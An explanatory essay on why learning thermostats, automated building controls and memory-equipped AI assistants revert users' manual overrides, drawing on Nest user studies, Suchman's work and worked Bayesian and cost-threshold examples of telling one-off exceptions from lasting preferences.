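# Why adaptive assistants silently undo user corrections, and how to make overrides last

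## What an override is and what can happen to it

An override is a manual change that a user makes to something an automatic system is controlling. The system might be a thermostat that warms the house before anyone gets up, office blinds that come down when the sun reaches the window, or an AI assistant that writes in the style it has inferred its user likes. These systems all get things wrong at times, so they let the user step in. If a system also learns from its users, it has to infer what each override meant, and a wrong inference can lead it to undo the change.

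A learning thermostat has been in a living room for a month, and it keeps the room at 20 °C from six each evening. On a cold Tuesday in January, someone turns the dial to 22. The room warms up, but on Wednesday evening it is at 20 again.

The 20 °C is the setpoint, the value a controller tries to reach. Lights can have setpoints too. An office lamp, for example, might adjust itself to keep 300 lux on a desk. The thermostat took the 20 °C from its learned schedule, a timetable of setpoints built from the household's past changes. Turning the dial to 22 was an override. Wednesday's 20 °C is a reversion, the system's return to its earlier behaviour after an override. It is a silent reversion if the user isn't told about it and is unlikely to notice.

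Whether the thermostat was wrong to set 20 °C on Wednesday depends on why the user had chosen 22 °C, which it had no way of knowing. Perhaps the user was coming down with flu and wanted one warm evening. Then the 22 °C was an exception, an override meant only for the present occasion, and returning to 20 °C was right. But if the user had been cold for weeks, the override expressed a standing preference, a wish meant to apply on later occasions too. The user might also have wanted something in between, such as 22 °C on weekday evenings or whenever a certain guest is staying. The scope of an override is the times, places, people and tasks that the user wants it to cover. A dial records only the temperature and gives the user no way to enter a scope.

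The Wednesday reversion on Google's Nest thermostats follows from a published rule. Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, which covers the Nest Thermostat E and the Nest Learning Thermostat up to its third generation, explains that temperatures chosen on the first day go into the schedule straight away. After about a week the thermostat becomes less sensitive and learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes, so turning the dial up on a single Tuesday in the fourth week does not change the schedule. If the user had turned it up again on Wednesday, the schedule would have changed for every day from Monday to Friday. If they had instead repeated the change the following Tuesday, only the Tuesday schedule would have changed. The persistence of an override (how long, and through which events, it stays in force) thus depends on when the user happens to make it and whether they repeat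 it.

Editing the schedule directly is a surer way to make 22 °C permanent. Auto-Schedule, the Nest's learning feature, leaves hand-edited entries alone, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*. A user who turns the dial may want the same result, but Auto-Schedule treats the edit as an instruction and the turn only as evidence. Many thermostats also offer a hold, an override that suspends the schedule for a set time or until someone cancels it. An open-ended hold on that Tuesday would have kept the room at 22 °C on Wednesday evening, but also all night and on Thursday with nobody at home.

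### Thermostats, blinds and lights

A manual thermostat has one setpoint and no schedule to revert to, so it stays at the temperature someone last set.

A programmable thermostat runs a timetable that the user enters. The user can override it without affecting the rest of the daily or weekly programme, as the utility OMU tells its customers, and an ordinary override lasts until the next scheduled change. Many people gave up on the timetable. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) cites a count by the manufacturer Carrier, which could remotely read the settings of 35,471 thermostats in New York and California homes. It found that 53% were in hold, which in effect made them manual thermostats. The count dates from 2003 and covers one manufacturer's devices in two states, so it is a poor guide to thermostats in general, but it shows the problem that makers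 of learning thermostats were trying to fix.

A learning thermostat writes the timetable itself. A "smart" thermostat need not learn anything, since ENERGY STAR's *How to Choose a Smart Thermostat* applies the term to Wi-Fi thermostats that people can control from a phone. The first mass-market learning thermostat in the United States was the Nest, released in October 2011 at $249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes its two learning and sensing features, Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. Auto-Schedule generates a timetable from the temperature changes that users make. It takes about a week to produce the first version and then keeps adapting it. If a motion sensor in the wall unit detects no movement for about two hours, Auto-Away switches to a temperature that the user has chosen for an empty house,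 which reduces the demand for heating or cooling. Either feature can change a temperature that somebody has just set.

Office systems are mostly simpler. Automatic blinds come down in strong sun and go up when it fades, while automatic lights dim as daylight increases and switch off when a room seems empty. These controllers commonly follow fixed rules and don't learn from the people in the room, who still override them often. *Building automation and perceived control* (Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues, 2014) reports a five-month study of motorised exterior blinds in 40 Dutch offices. Users initiated 73.6% of the 3,433 adjustments, and in most of the offices the automatic mode ended up permanently off.

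*Interface design for lighting and shading controls* (De la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology that reproduced the events of the January evening in a few minutes. Twenty participants set the lights to 50% and the roller shade to halfway, then sat down to work at a computer. While they worked, the system changed both settings, and the participants then had to restore them. The experiment tested control panels, not learning, but the same sequence matters in every building discussed here: a person sets something, the system changes it, and the person sets it again.

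An office system could probably learn something from its users' overrides. *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds* reports on ten German offices with automatic exterior blinds and a manual override, monitored from March to December 2000. Individuals consistently kept to the same strategy for their blinds and electric lights. The sample is small, but a learning controller needs habits that steady, and they suggest that a good share of overrides express standing preferences rather than noise.

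### Five fates of an override

Suppose a system has accepted an override and is obeying it for the moment. The override may last exactly as long as the user wanted. Failing that, five things can happen to it:

- It expires on a timer. The 22 °C ends at half past ten, when the schedule moves to its night setting.
- Older data outweigh it. A household starts out with 72 °F (about 22 °C) at nine in the morning, then a few weeks later turns the dial to 69 °F (about 21 °C) again and again, and the learned schedule stays at 72.
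- The system learns it too broadly. Two warm evenings in a row, a Friday and a Saturday, change the schedule for all seven days of the week.
- Another party's command displaces it. An electricity company turns the thermostat down during a peak in demand.
- The system loses it from storage. Someone removes the thermostat from the account, and its schedules go too.

These cases are realistic. The morning household is an example from Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), which introduced a redesigned learning algorithm and acknowledged that the previous one would have missed the change to 69 °F. Nest Labs did not publish the weights, so the exact reason for the miss is unknown, but the company listed slow response to changes after the first few weeks among the problems it had set out to fix. The most likely cause is that the learner had settled on 72 after weeks of use. The Friday-and-Saturday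 rule is Google's. Efficiency Works' *Smart thermostats* explains that some smart thermostats let utilities make temporary adjustments when energy use is high. Google's *Temperature schedules for the Nest thermostat* describes how schedules are deleted along with the account link.

The five are not always easy to tell apart. The Nest's Auto-Away feature, for example, switches to an energy-saving temperature when the house seems empty, and this takes precedence over the regular schedule. If the sensor misses a person sitting still at a desk, that person loses the temperature they chose. It makes sense to count this as displacement because, as with the utility, something that ranks above the user's setting has replaced it, even though no other party gave a command.

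Users would not describe all five as "being undone". A reasonable test is whether the system returned to its earlier behaviour within the scope the user intended. By that test, expiry undoes an override in some cases but not in others. If the user wanted one warm evening, the timer worked correctly, and a thermostat that kept the bedroom at 22 all night would be faulty. If the user wanted every evening to be warmer, the same timer undid the change and will do so again tomorrow.

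A schedule that stays at 72 is harder to excuse when someone has turned the dial to 69 day after day, because the repetition clearly signals a standing preference and the schedule undoes it every morning. Displacement undoes even an exception, because it cuts the override short while the person who made it is still in the room. That person may have agreed to this when signing up with the utility, which makes the displacement legitimate but doesn't make the room more comfortable. Loss from storage mostly affects standing preferences, since an exception has usually ended before anybody deletes anything. It can also be a side effect of changing another setting. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, clearing the weekly schedule on the current fourth-generation Nest also erases the learned temperature preferences, which a user who only wanted to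 tidy the schedule might not expect.

Learning too broadly differs from the other outcomes because the override survives but spreads to days the user never had in mind. As it spreads, it can replace one of the user's older overrides. If the same household had earlier settled on a cool 19 °C for Sundays, warmer settings chosen on Friday and Saturday evenings could replace it, and on Sunday the user would rightly feel that their correction had been undone.

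### What counts as an adaptive assistant

Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, defines a user-adaptive system as one that takes in information about an individual user, learns or infers a model of that user, and applies the model to decide how to behave. With little change, this definition covers both a thermostat and a chatbot. Jameson contrasts this with an adaptable system, which users explicitly tailor to their preferences. A programmable thermostat is adaptable. Blinds that follow a fixed rule about sunlight are automatic but not adaptive, and they are adaptable only if someone can change the rule.

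An adaptive assistant is a system that carries out tasks for a user, builds a record of the user's wishes from what they do or say, and later acts on that record without a new instruction. The learning thermostat's record is the schedule it builds from the user's dial turns, and it acts on that schedule when it heats the room to 20 °C at six.

For an AI assistant the information is conversation, and the record is a memory store: notes that the assistant keeps outside the conversation and retrieves later. The store is needed because a language model works only from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when such notes do harm, sets out the simplest arrangement formally. The store *M* is a set of short statements about the user, and when the user opens a new session with a query *q*, the model receives the prompt

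*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*],

where the double bar means that the two pieces of text stand one after the other. The model then generates its answer from *p*. Nothing inside the model has changed. An old wish affects the answer only if a statement of it is somewhere in *p*.

An assistant with no memory store starts every conversation with *q* alone, and people do not always realise this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who referred to earlier sessions as if the model could still read them. One of them protested, "no, i gave you the script already".

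Memory in commercial assistants has since become more elaborate. ChatGPT's first version, in April 2024, kept a list of saved notes and depended on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process introduced in April 2025 also draws on past chats, and a more capable version followed in 2026. The chatbot is now more like the thermostat, because it picks up wishes that nobody asked it to record. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not retain every detail, and that information derived from past chats can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember.

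A thermostat receives an override as a number, while an AI assistant may be told the reason for it. Yang and Newman point out that the learning part of the early Nest registered only control changes, and users had no convenient way to mark which ones it should learn from and which it should ignore. The 2014 redesign added more signals, including room temperature, whether anyone was home, and the absence of any adjustment, but none of these is a reason. A correction, meaning an override given to an AI assistant in words or by editing its work, can specify its own scope, which a dial setting can't. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once asked for concise answers. If that user later writes "be detailed this time", the assistant should treat the request as an exception and keep the stored preference. If the user writes "from now on, be more detailed",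 the new request should replace it.

An assistant can also fail to follow a correction it has stored. Zhou and colleagues also tested coding assistants that had an ordinary memory store of one user's past corrections. Across six models, the assistants still violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied to the new tasks. Sometimes an assistant retrieved the relevant note, or repeated the rule in its plan, and then finished the job the old way.

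## Is an override an exception or a lasting preference?

Yang and Newman heard two opposite complaints about learning from people who lived with the first Nest thermostats. Some had changed the temperature for one occasion and found the change added to their schedule. Others had chosen a temperature and watched the thermostat go back to the old one. The two complaints were sometimes about the same model in similar houses.

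### Nineteen households with a Nest

Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households in eight US states, for 45 minutes on average. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. They noted when people came and went, what changes people made on the Nest thermostat and how they felt about it, and they uploaded screenshots of the learned schedule once a week. The researchers could then look in the diary for the cause of a schedule change. Eight of the ten households had owned their Nest for less than three weeks when the diary began, so the diaries mostly cover the period when the thermostat was learning its first schedule.

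Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men. The participants were fairly affluent, technically skilled and keen on new gadgets, and the researchers recruited some of them because they had posted publicly about their Nest. They were better equipped than most people to make a learning thermostat work, so an average household would probably have more difficulty. But they also adjusted it more. One participant, P17, kept changing the settings in the first week "because it was fun to do", and those changes were a poor basis for a schedule.

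P16, a software designer, was happy with his Nest in February but was thinking of uninstalling it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The Nest then made the lower temperature routine. "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions," he told the researchers, and he could not train it to make different ones. He also objected that the thermostat followed clock times, but his household did not.

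P13, an interaction designer, had the opposite problem. P13 set the thermostat to 75 °F (about 24 °C) for the evening and wanted it to stay there "definitely for this night", but the thermostat changed it back. P13 called the device "arrogant" and wondered whether some setting would make it less so. The paper doesn't identify the cause, which may have been the next entry on the schedule or the Auto-Away feature. Either way, the override ended before the evening did, so it failed even as an exception. The remark doesn't make clear whether P13 also wanted 75 °F on other evenings.

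Nine of the 23 participants (P1, P3, P7, P11, P12, P14, P15, P18 and P23) reported that the Nest remembered their settings well enough. Eight (P2, P5, P8, P9, P13, P16, P17 and P21) found that the learning did not work well, and the other six appear in neither group. Yang and Newman call the nine "more than half", which is true of the 17 people they name but not of all 23 (39%). Each group includes two people who share a home, so the count by household is eight to seven.

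Length of ownership doesn't explain the split, since the satisfied group had owned the thermostat for a median of 2.5 months and the other group for 2.75. Regular habits are a better explanation. Many of the nine kept a steady timetable or steady temperatures, so the Nest had few exceptions to misread. But people in both groups had to revise the learned schedule by hand, so "well enough" reflects both how accurate the learning was and how much correcting they were willing to do.

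P17's first Nest schedule was "all over the map", so he erased it and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day, to give the Nest less to memorise. After nine months he reported that it had stopped learning once he deleted the temporary changes it had kept. He had entered everything on the schedule himself, and he thought the failure was "probably my fault". A later Google rule may explain it differently. Auto-Schedule leaves hand-edited entries alone, so it would have had little to adjust in his schedule. If the 2012 software worked the same way, the Nest was following P17's edits correctly, but he had no way of finding out.

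### Suchman's two gaps

Yang and Newman trace these failures to two gaps that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman identified in the 1980s. A machine has limited information about what its user is doing and the circumstances, and the user has trouble recognising the machine's limits.

Suchman's 1985 report to Xerox, *Plans and Situated Actions*, analysed recordings of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. They worked in pairs, so they talked about what they were trying to do. Suchman set out each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions that it could, what the machine showed them, and the designers' reason for showing it. The users' talk explained nearly everything, but it was all in the first column because the machine could not detect it.

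In one session, the users wanted four copies of a document several pages long. The instructions were to load all the pages at once, but they loaded only the first and pressed Start. The program required only that the sensors detect paper in the feeder, so the machine printed four copies and reported that the copies had been made. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. Anyone in the room who knew the copier would have caught the mistake then, but the sensors could not, because loading one page of several affects the feeder in the same way as loading a one-page document. When the users put in page two, the next instruction was to remove the original, and the job stalled.

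In a 1986 talk, published with a new afterword as *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021), Suchman described the user's actions as reaching the machine "through a pin-hole". A thermostat dial conveys similarly little about the user. The log entry would have been the same whether P16's family turned the temperature down for a visitor or another family turned it down for good.

The second gap also appears throughout the Nest interviews, where users had to guess from the thermostat's behaviour how it was learning their preferences. P7 wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it, and how long it would need to pick up a new pattern. P2 couldn't tell whether the learning had finished. P14 suspected that he had trained Auto-Away to stay off by pressing the thermostat too often to show that someone was home. Months later, he decided that the unit was on the wrong wall to detect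 movement.

Yang and Newman accept that the Nest they studied lacked useful inputs, including occupancy, the presence of particular residents and guests, activity levels, humidity, outdoor temperature and sunshine. They think designers could add all of these fairly easily, but they argue that gaps would remain however many sensors a thermostat had, because some behaviour is unpredictable, some preferences change, some routines are unstable, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They conclude that the system needs help from the user. One of their proposals is exception flagging, which lets people tell the system not to learn from a particular input.

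Suchman argued more broadly that nobody ever definitively determines the intent behind an action, and in the 2021 afterword she maintained that her argument still held after decades of "massive data capture". On her account, people still judge one another's intentions well enough to get through the day because conversation gives them ways to notice and repair misunderstandings. A thermostat doesn't need certainty either, but it matters how far the available evidence can narrow the possible intentions.

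### How much a repeated override reveals

A small calculation helps here. The numbers are invented for illustration, and a real system would have to estimate them.

Suppose someone turns the dial from 20 to 22 °C on a Tuesday evening. The override is either a standing preference or an exception, and from experience with many households the system starts with a probability of 0.3 that it is a standing preference. The system returns to 20 and waits for the next comparable day. If the person has a standing preference, the chance that they turn the dial up again is 0.8. It isn't 1, because they may be out or may not bother. If Tuesday was an exception, the chance is 0.1. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

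P(standing | repeat) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

P(standing | no repeat) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 0.09.

One repeat of the override raises the probability that it reflects a lasting preference from 0.3 to about 0.77, and no repeat lowers it to about 0.09. Because a single evening can change the estimate this much, waiting for a second, similar change is an attractive rule for a learning thermostat.

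The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 chance that an exception repeats, which would be too low during a visit like the one P16 described. While a guest is staying, an exception repeats almost as reliably as a lasting preference. If the chance of a repeat is 0.8 in both cases, the probability of a lasting preference stays at 0.3 however many evenings pass. A system still using 0.1 would wrongly put that probability above 99% after three repeats. This may have happened in P16's house, although the paper doesn't report how long the daughter stayed or how many changes the family made.

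The 0.8 repeat rate is also uncertain, because people with a standing preference may put up with a setting they dislike instead of correcting it. Before getting a Nest, P22 found her thermostat so confusing that when the house was too cold in summer, she wore a sweatshirt instead of raising the temperature. A learning system watching that thermostat would have inferred that she was content. If people with a standing preference repeat the override only 40% of the time, the absence of a repeat lowers the probability of a lasting preference to 0.22 instead of 0.09.

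Some logged overrides are neither exceptions nor lasting preferences. *Genie* (2016), a 21-month study of office thermostats, found changes that looked like user actions but came from faulty devices. One thermostat's setpoint kept moving in the middle of the night, and another's jumped by an impossible 12 °F (nearly 7 °C). A learner needs to discard these false overrides before inferring preferences.

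People also add noise when they try several settings before finding a comfortable one. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, Kane and Sharma (2019) used data volunteered by ecobee thermostat owners, focusing on about 1,400 single-occupant homes. The average occupant changed the temperature by hand 0.9 times a day. More than half of these changes replaced the person's own earlier setting rather than the automation's. About a fifth of users made several more changes in a row after the first. Kane and Sharma link this to the common but mistaken belief that a higher setting heats a room faster. Someone who turns the dial to 25°C to warm up quickly and then down to 22°C only wants 22°C. A learner that counted each change as separate evidence would wrongly record a preference for 25°C.

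Engineers often simply treat an override as a sign of discomfort. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulation environment for managing energy in groups of buildings, does this in its model of when occupants override a thermostat. The assumption is sensible for predicting when someone will change the setting, but it is little help in deciding what to learn, because a person with flu and a person who has been cold for weeks are both uncomfortable. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, makes the related point that a log records what changed and when, but several explanations can fit the same override. Choosing between them takes knowledge of the household and the residents' own accounts.

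### What more sensors would settle

Suchman acknowledged in a footnote that a designer could add a test for the photocopier mistake, such as checking that the feeder held more than one sheet. She saw such a test as a substitute for hearing the users talk, and expected it to work better for some versions of the problem than for others. (A sheet count would also raise a false alarm for anyone copying a one-page document.) The sensors that the early Nest lacked would likewise work better for some problems than for others.

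Occupancy data would help most when an override is not repeated. If nobody was home the following Tuesday, the untouched dial is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 0.3 instead of falling to 0.09. The data would also reveal some faults, because if a setpoint changes in an empty building, nobody changed it by hand. But it would not show who turned the dial or why.

Motion sensors are also least reliable where the learner relies on them. Kane and Sharma cite a test in which the sensors had only a 33% chance of detecting someone who was present and a 3% chance of falsely detecting someone in an empty room. A detection is therefore good evidence that somebody is there, but a single reading without one is poor evidence that the room is empty, since it is only about 1.4 times as likely in an empty room as in an occupied one. A whole evening of readings would be stronger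 evidence, which is why Kane and Sharma bridged gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) compared several scenarios for controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In the scenario without explicit occupancy information, the system still kept manual overrides to a reasonable number by relying on past feedback. This supports the idea that repeated input provides much of the information a system needs. But the number of overrides is an indirect measure of how well a system has learned users' preferences, since people who give up also stop overriding.

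Guest data would have helped P16 more. Suppose a guest is in the house for 40% of exceptions but only 10% of overrides that express a standing preference. A guest's presence then lowers the probability of a standing preference from 0.3 to about 0.1, and the system should also predict repeated overrides until the guest leaves. That would prevent many errors, but not all. The family might discover that they sleep better in a cool house and keep the setting after the daughter has gone, or she might move in. A sensor that detects an extra person also can't detect that the daughter dislikes hot weather, which is what mattered in this case.

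A calendar can supply some of the information that sensors miss. Yang and Newman mention a household expecting five guests for dinner in an hour. If the dinner is in the calendar, the system can treat that evening's override as an exception. For a longer visit, the entry would also give an end date, which a dial setting doesn't include. But calendars leave out unplanned events such as the flu, and a family that doesn't live by the clock, as P16 put it, is unlikely to keep a calendar that a thermostat could rely on.

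The premise about rare events is the weakest part of the argument that sensors cannot close the gap. A pregnant daughter's visit is rare in one home, but a manufacturer with a million thermostats has data from thousands of such visits and could learn how the resulting overrides usually end. Unstable routines are a harder problem, because better sensors may only measure the instability more precisely.

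The premise about changing preferences is stronger than it seems because, as Yang and Newman admit, users may not always be able to say when they act whether an action is exceptional. P13 was certain about that night and may not have thought about the next one. If a person hasn't decided about later evenings, there is no intention for a sensor or a question to reveal. The strict claim that some uncertainty will remain therefore holds, but the study cannot show how much, because every household had the same thermostat with the same few inputs.

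More context helps only if the system uses it properly. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight AI language models on pairs of situations described in words. In each pair, the user made the same request and held the same preference, but a good answer would follow that preference in only one of the situations. The models tended to apply it in both, even though they had the information that a thermostat lacks.

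### The cost of each mistake

A probability doesn't settle what the system should do. That also depends on how bad each error would be. Let *p* be the probability that an override expresses a standing preference, *c*₁ the cost of wrongly learning an exception, and *c*₂ the cost of wrongly forgetting a standing preference. Learning the override has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁, since it is a mistake only if the override was an exception. Forgetting it has an expected cost of *pc*₂. Learning is the cheaper choice when

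(1 − *p*)*c*₁ < *pc*₂, which means *p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If wrongly learning an override is as bad as wrongly forgetting one, the threshold is 0.5, so the system ignores a single override (0.3) but learns one that the user repeats (0.77). If wrongly learning is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.8, and even one repeat is not enough. If wrongly forgetting is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the system should learn the first override. In this example, Google's published rule of waiting for two similar changes acts like a threshold between 0.3 and 0.77, while its practice of putting first-day temperatures straight into the schedule acts like one below 0.3.

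Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Under the same invented probabilities, 300 of every 1,000 overrides are standing preferences and 700 are exceptions. By the end of the next comparable day, users have repeated 240 of the standing preferences and 70 of the exceptions.

| Threshold for *p* | What the system learns | Exceptions wrongly learned | Standing preferences wrongly forgotten |
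|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Every override | 700 | 0 |
| Between 0.09 and 0.77 | Only repeated overrides | 70 | 60 |
| Above 0.77 | Nothing | 0 | 300 |

A system can eliminate one kind of error only by learning from every override or from none, and either policy makes the other kind as frequent as it can be. This is true whatever the particular numbers are, because the system has to treat identical records identically. Suppose a record, such as two warm evenings in a row, can come from users who meant an exception or from users who meant a lasting change. Learning from that record is wrong for the first group, and ignoring it is wrong for the second. Better evidence makes such overlaps rarer, but both errors disappear only if no record can come from both kinds of user.

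Waiting longer reduces errors only slightly. Suppose the system watches for two comparable days instead of one, and repeats on the two days are independent. With a threshold of 0.5, it should now learn only the overrides that users repeat on both days. It then wrongly learns 7 exceptions and fails to keep 108 standing preferences, for a total of 115 errors, down from 130. Everyone with a standing preference also has to reset the dial, or put up with the wrong temperature, for another day.

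The harm from a mistake is easier to change than its probability. Wrongly learning an exception does a lot of harm if the setting comes back every day and the user can't find out how to stop it, which was roughly P16's experience. It does little harm if the user can delete the entry from a phone in a few seconds. Yang and Newman found that some participants were satisfied partly because the Nest's apps made the schedule fairly easy to correct. Making corrections easier lowers *c*₁, which justifies a lower threshold and lets the thermostat learn sooner.

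Easy editing limits that harm only while somebody is checking the schedule. Many participants checked it at first, but most paid less attention once it had settled. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi went on to study this problem of lasting engagement among Nest users in *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014). An exception that gets into the schedule after attention drops can keep changing the temperature for weeks before anyone deletes it.

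## How a learning controller turns an override into a new setting

A controller that uses Bayes' rule treats an override as evidence about what the user wants. Other controllers treat it as a disturbance and return to their earlier behavior once it ends, or as a penalty to keep low along with the energy bill. How a controller treats overrides matters more than how well it learns. One that treats them as disturbances never keeps an override, however often the user repeats it, and one that treats them as penalties keeps an override only when doing so lowers the combined total of penalties and energy bill.

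### Waiting it out

In *Daylight and Electric Lighting Control Systems Design Guide*, Morel (2005) describes a controller for roll-down blinds produced by DELTA, a research project led from Lausanne between 1994 and 1996. While someone was in the room, the controller chose a blind position from the strength of the direct sun on the façade, the brightness of the sky and the angle at which the sun struck the window. It closed the blind when strong sun hit the glass fairly directly. The user could raise the blind again at any time, but after a fixed interval, normally 30 or 60 minutes, the controller took over again and lowered it if the sun was still on the window. Its rules would have stayed the same even if someone had raised the blind every sunny morning for a year.

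A temporary override suits exceptions well. A person who opens the blind to look at something in the street gets the view, and the room later returns to a sensible state without anyone having to remember to reset it. But a temporary override is useless for standing preferences. By 2005 Morel was recommending that a controller wait for a reasonable time after an override, typically one or two hours, and adapt its setpoints. The guide includes DELTA mainly as a teaching example, because DELTA doesn't meet several of the later guidelines.

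### Putting a price on an override

The computer scientist Michael Mozer turned a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado, into a home that controlled its own lights, heating, ventilation and hot water. Mozer (1998), in *The Neural Network House*, explains why the obvious method would not do. In supervised learning, the setting that a resident chose would become the target for the system to reproduce, and energy costs would play no part. Mozer wanted the house to save energy too. The controller therefore tries to minimise a long-run average cost,

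*J*(*t*₀) = E[ lim *κ*→∞ (1/*κ*) Σ ( *d*(*x*ₜ) + *e*(*u*ₜ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the *κ* time steps after *t*₀. Here *x*ₜ is the state of the house at time *t*, *u*ₜ is what the controller decides to do, *d* is the cost of discomfort and *e* is the cost of energy. An override counts as a sign of discomfort and adds to *d*.

Mozer expressed both costs in dollars so that they could be compared. Energy already has a price, but converting discomfort to dollars required what the paper calls a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor". Mozer tried two ways of finding one. The first estimated how much productivity residents lose when the house does not meet their wishes. The second adjusted the factor over several months according to what residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

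When a resident first enters a room, the lighting controller leaves the light off because it starts by assuming that nobody has a preference. If the resident turns the light on, the controller assigns darkness a discomfort cost higher than the cost of the electricity. On the next visit, it turns the light on at the lowest intensity. If the resident makes it brighter, the controller raises the discomfort cost of the lowest intensity too and tries a brighter one. Within three or four visits, it finds the dimmest light the resident will accept. It still tries lower settings from time to time and takes the lack of a correction as approval.

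Pricing an override means that the system can understand it perfectly and still undo it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bright light costs 4 cents an evening more than a dim one. A resident who finds the room dim turns the light up with probability *q*, which causes *m* cents of misery and uses the 4 cents of electricity anyway. Starting dim then costs *q*(*m* + 4) on average and starting bright costs 4, so dim is cheaper whenever

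*q* < 4 / (*m* + 4).

With misery priced at 12 cents, the threshold is 0.25, so a resident who turns up the light on six evenings in ten will soon find it bright on arrival. At 1 cent, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the same resident will walk into a dim room every evening, however much data the controller collects, unless the price changes.

Companies still sell controllers of this kind. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a system for commercial buildings that makes small temperature changes and watches for reactions. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a method that compares options by trying them repeatedly. The system "wins" when it lowers energy use without provoking a response and "loses" when an override signals discomfort. This is Mozer's scheme without the dollar values, and the vendor's page doesn't state how many wins offset a loss.

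The balance is also hard to strike in practice. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares two ways of controlling home heating and cooling. Reinforcement learning, which Mozer used for lighting setpoints, finds good actions by trial and error, while model predictive control plans ahead using an explicit model of the building. Reinforcement learning used 22% less energy than the existing controller, and model predictive control used 20% less. But reinforcement learning left occupants slightly less comfortable, and it performed worse than model predictive control once the researchers accounted for comfort. They also had trouble keeping the learning reliable while people were living in the home.

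### Guillemin's lighting rule

Antoine Guillemin, a doctoral student in the Lausanne laboratory that had coordinated DELTA, set out to build a controller that learned from overrides without losing the energy savings. *Using Genetic Algorithms to Take into Account User Wishes* (Guillemin, 2003) treats heating, lighting and blinds each differently. The heating controller adopted any temperature a user chose as the new setpoint. Guillemin thought this was enough because a standard model of thermal comfort predicts that fewer than 10% of people are dissatisfied within 2.5 °C of the best temperature.

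The lighting controller was more cautious. When someone adjusted the lamps, it paused for three minutes so that they could find the level they wanted. It then estimated the total light in the room from daylight and lamps, and treated that as the desired level, *E*wish. It ignored anything the user did after pausing automatic control, as well as switch-offs when the person then left the room or when daylight alone already exceeded the setpoint.

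Next, the controller averaged the wish with the current setpoint *E*set, to soften the effect of a mistaken one:

*E*av = (*E*wish + *E*set) / 2.

If the average was lower than the current setpoint, it became the new setpoint at once. If it was higher, a cap applied. The cap depends on *E*sys, the light that the lamps provide at full power, and limits the increase to

Δ*E*max = 0.2 *E*sys² / *E*set when *E*set > √0.2 *E*sys,

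Δ*E*max = √0.2 *E*sys when *E*set ≤ √0.2 *E*sys.

The new setpoint is the lower of *E*av and *E*set + Δ*E*max. Guillemin chose the cap so that a setpoint already equal to *E*sys could rise by no more than 20% at a time, reasoning that the lamps' designer had made them bright enough for work at night.

Take a room where *E*sys is 200 lux and the setpoint is also 200. On a fairly bright afternoon, with the help of daylight, someone brings the desk up to 400 lux. The average is 300, but the cap allows an increase of only 0.2 × 200² / 200 = 40 lux, so the controller settles on 240. The person has to keep asking:

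| Request for 400 lux | Average of wish and old setpoint | Highest value the cap allows | New setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| 2nd | 320 | 273 | 273 |
| 3rd | 337 | 303 | 303 |
| 4th | 351 | 329 | 329 |
| 5th | 365 | 353 | 353 |
| 6th | 377 | 376 | 376 |
| 7th | 388 | 397 | 388 |

Only at the seventh request does the cap stop mattering. From then on each request halves the remaining distance to 400.

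There is no cap on decreases. If the setpoint is 400 and a user asks for 200, it drops to 300 at once, while raising it by the same amount takes three requests. The imbalance is worse when two people share the room. If one of them has raised the setpoint to 353 over five requests and the other asks once for 200, it drops to 277, which cancels about three of those five requests.

At low setpoints the other cap applies, a fixed limit of √0.2 *E*sys. For this room that is about 89 lux, so a setpoint of 50 can rise to at most 139 in one step. Without this cap, the permitted increase would grow without bound as the setpoint approached zero. The two formulas give the same value at the setpoint where one replaces the other, so the limit doesn't jump there.

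A system can sensibly hedge between learning an override completely and forgetting it by moving the setpoint part of the way. If the harm from a wrong setpoint grows with the square of the error, the best value is *p* × (the wish) + (1 − *p*) × (the old setpoint), where *p* is again the probability of a standing preference. Always moving halfway therefore amounts to assuming that *p* is 0.5 for every override. But a compromise may suit none of the user's activities. If a person wants 400 lux for drawing and 200 for everything else, 300 is too dim for drawing and too bright for the rest.

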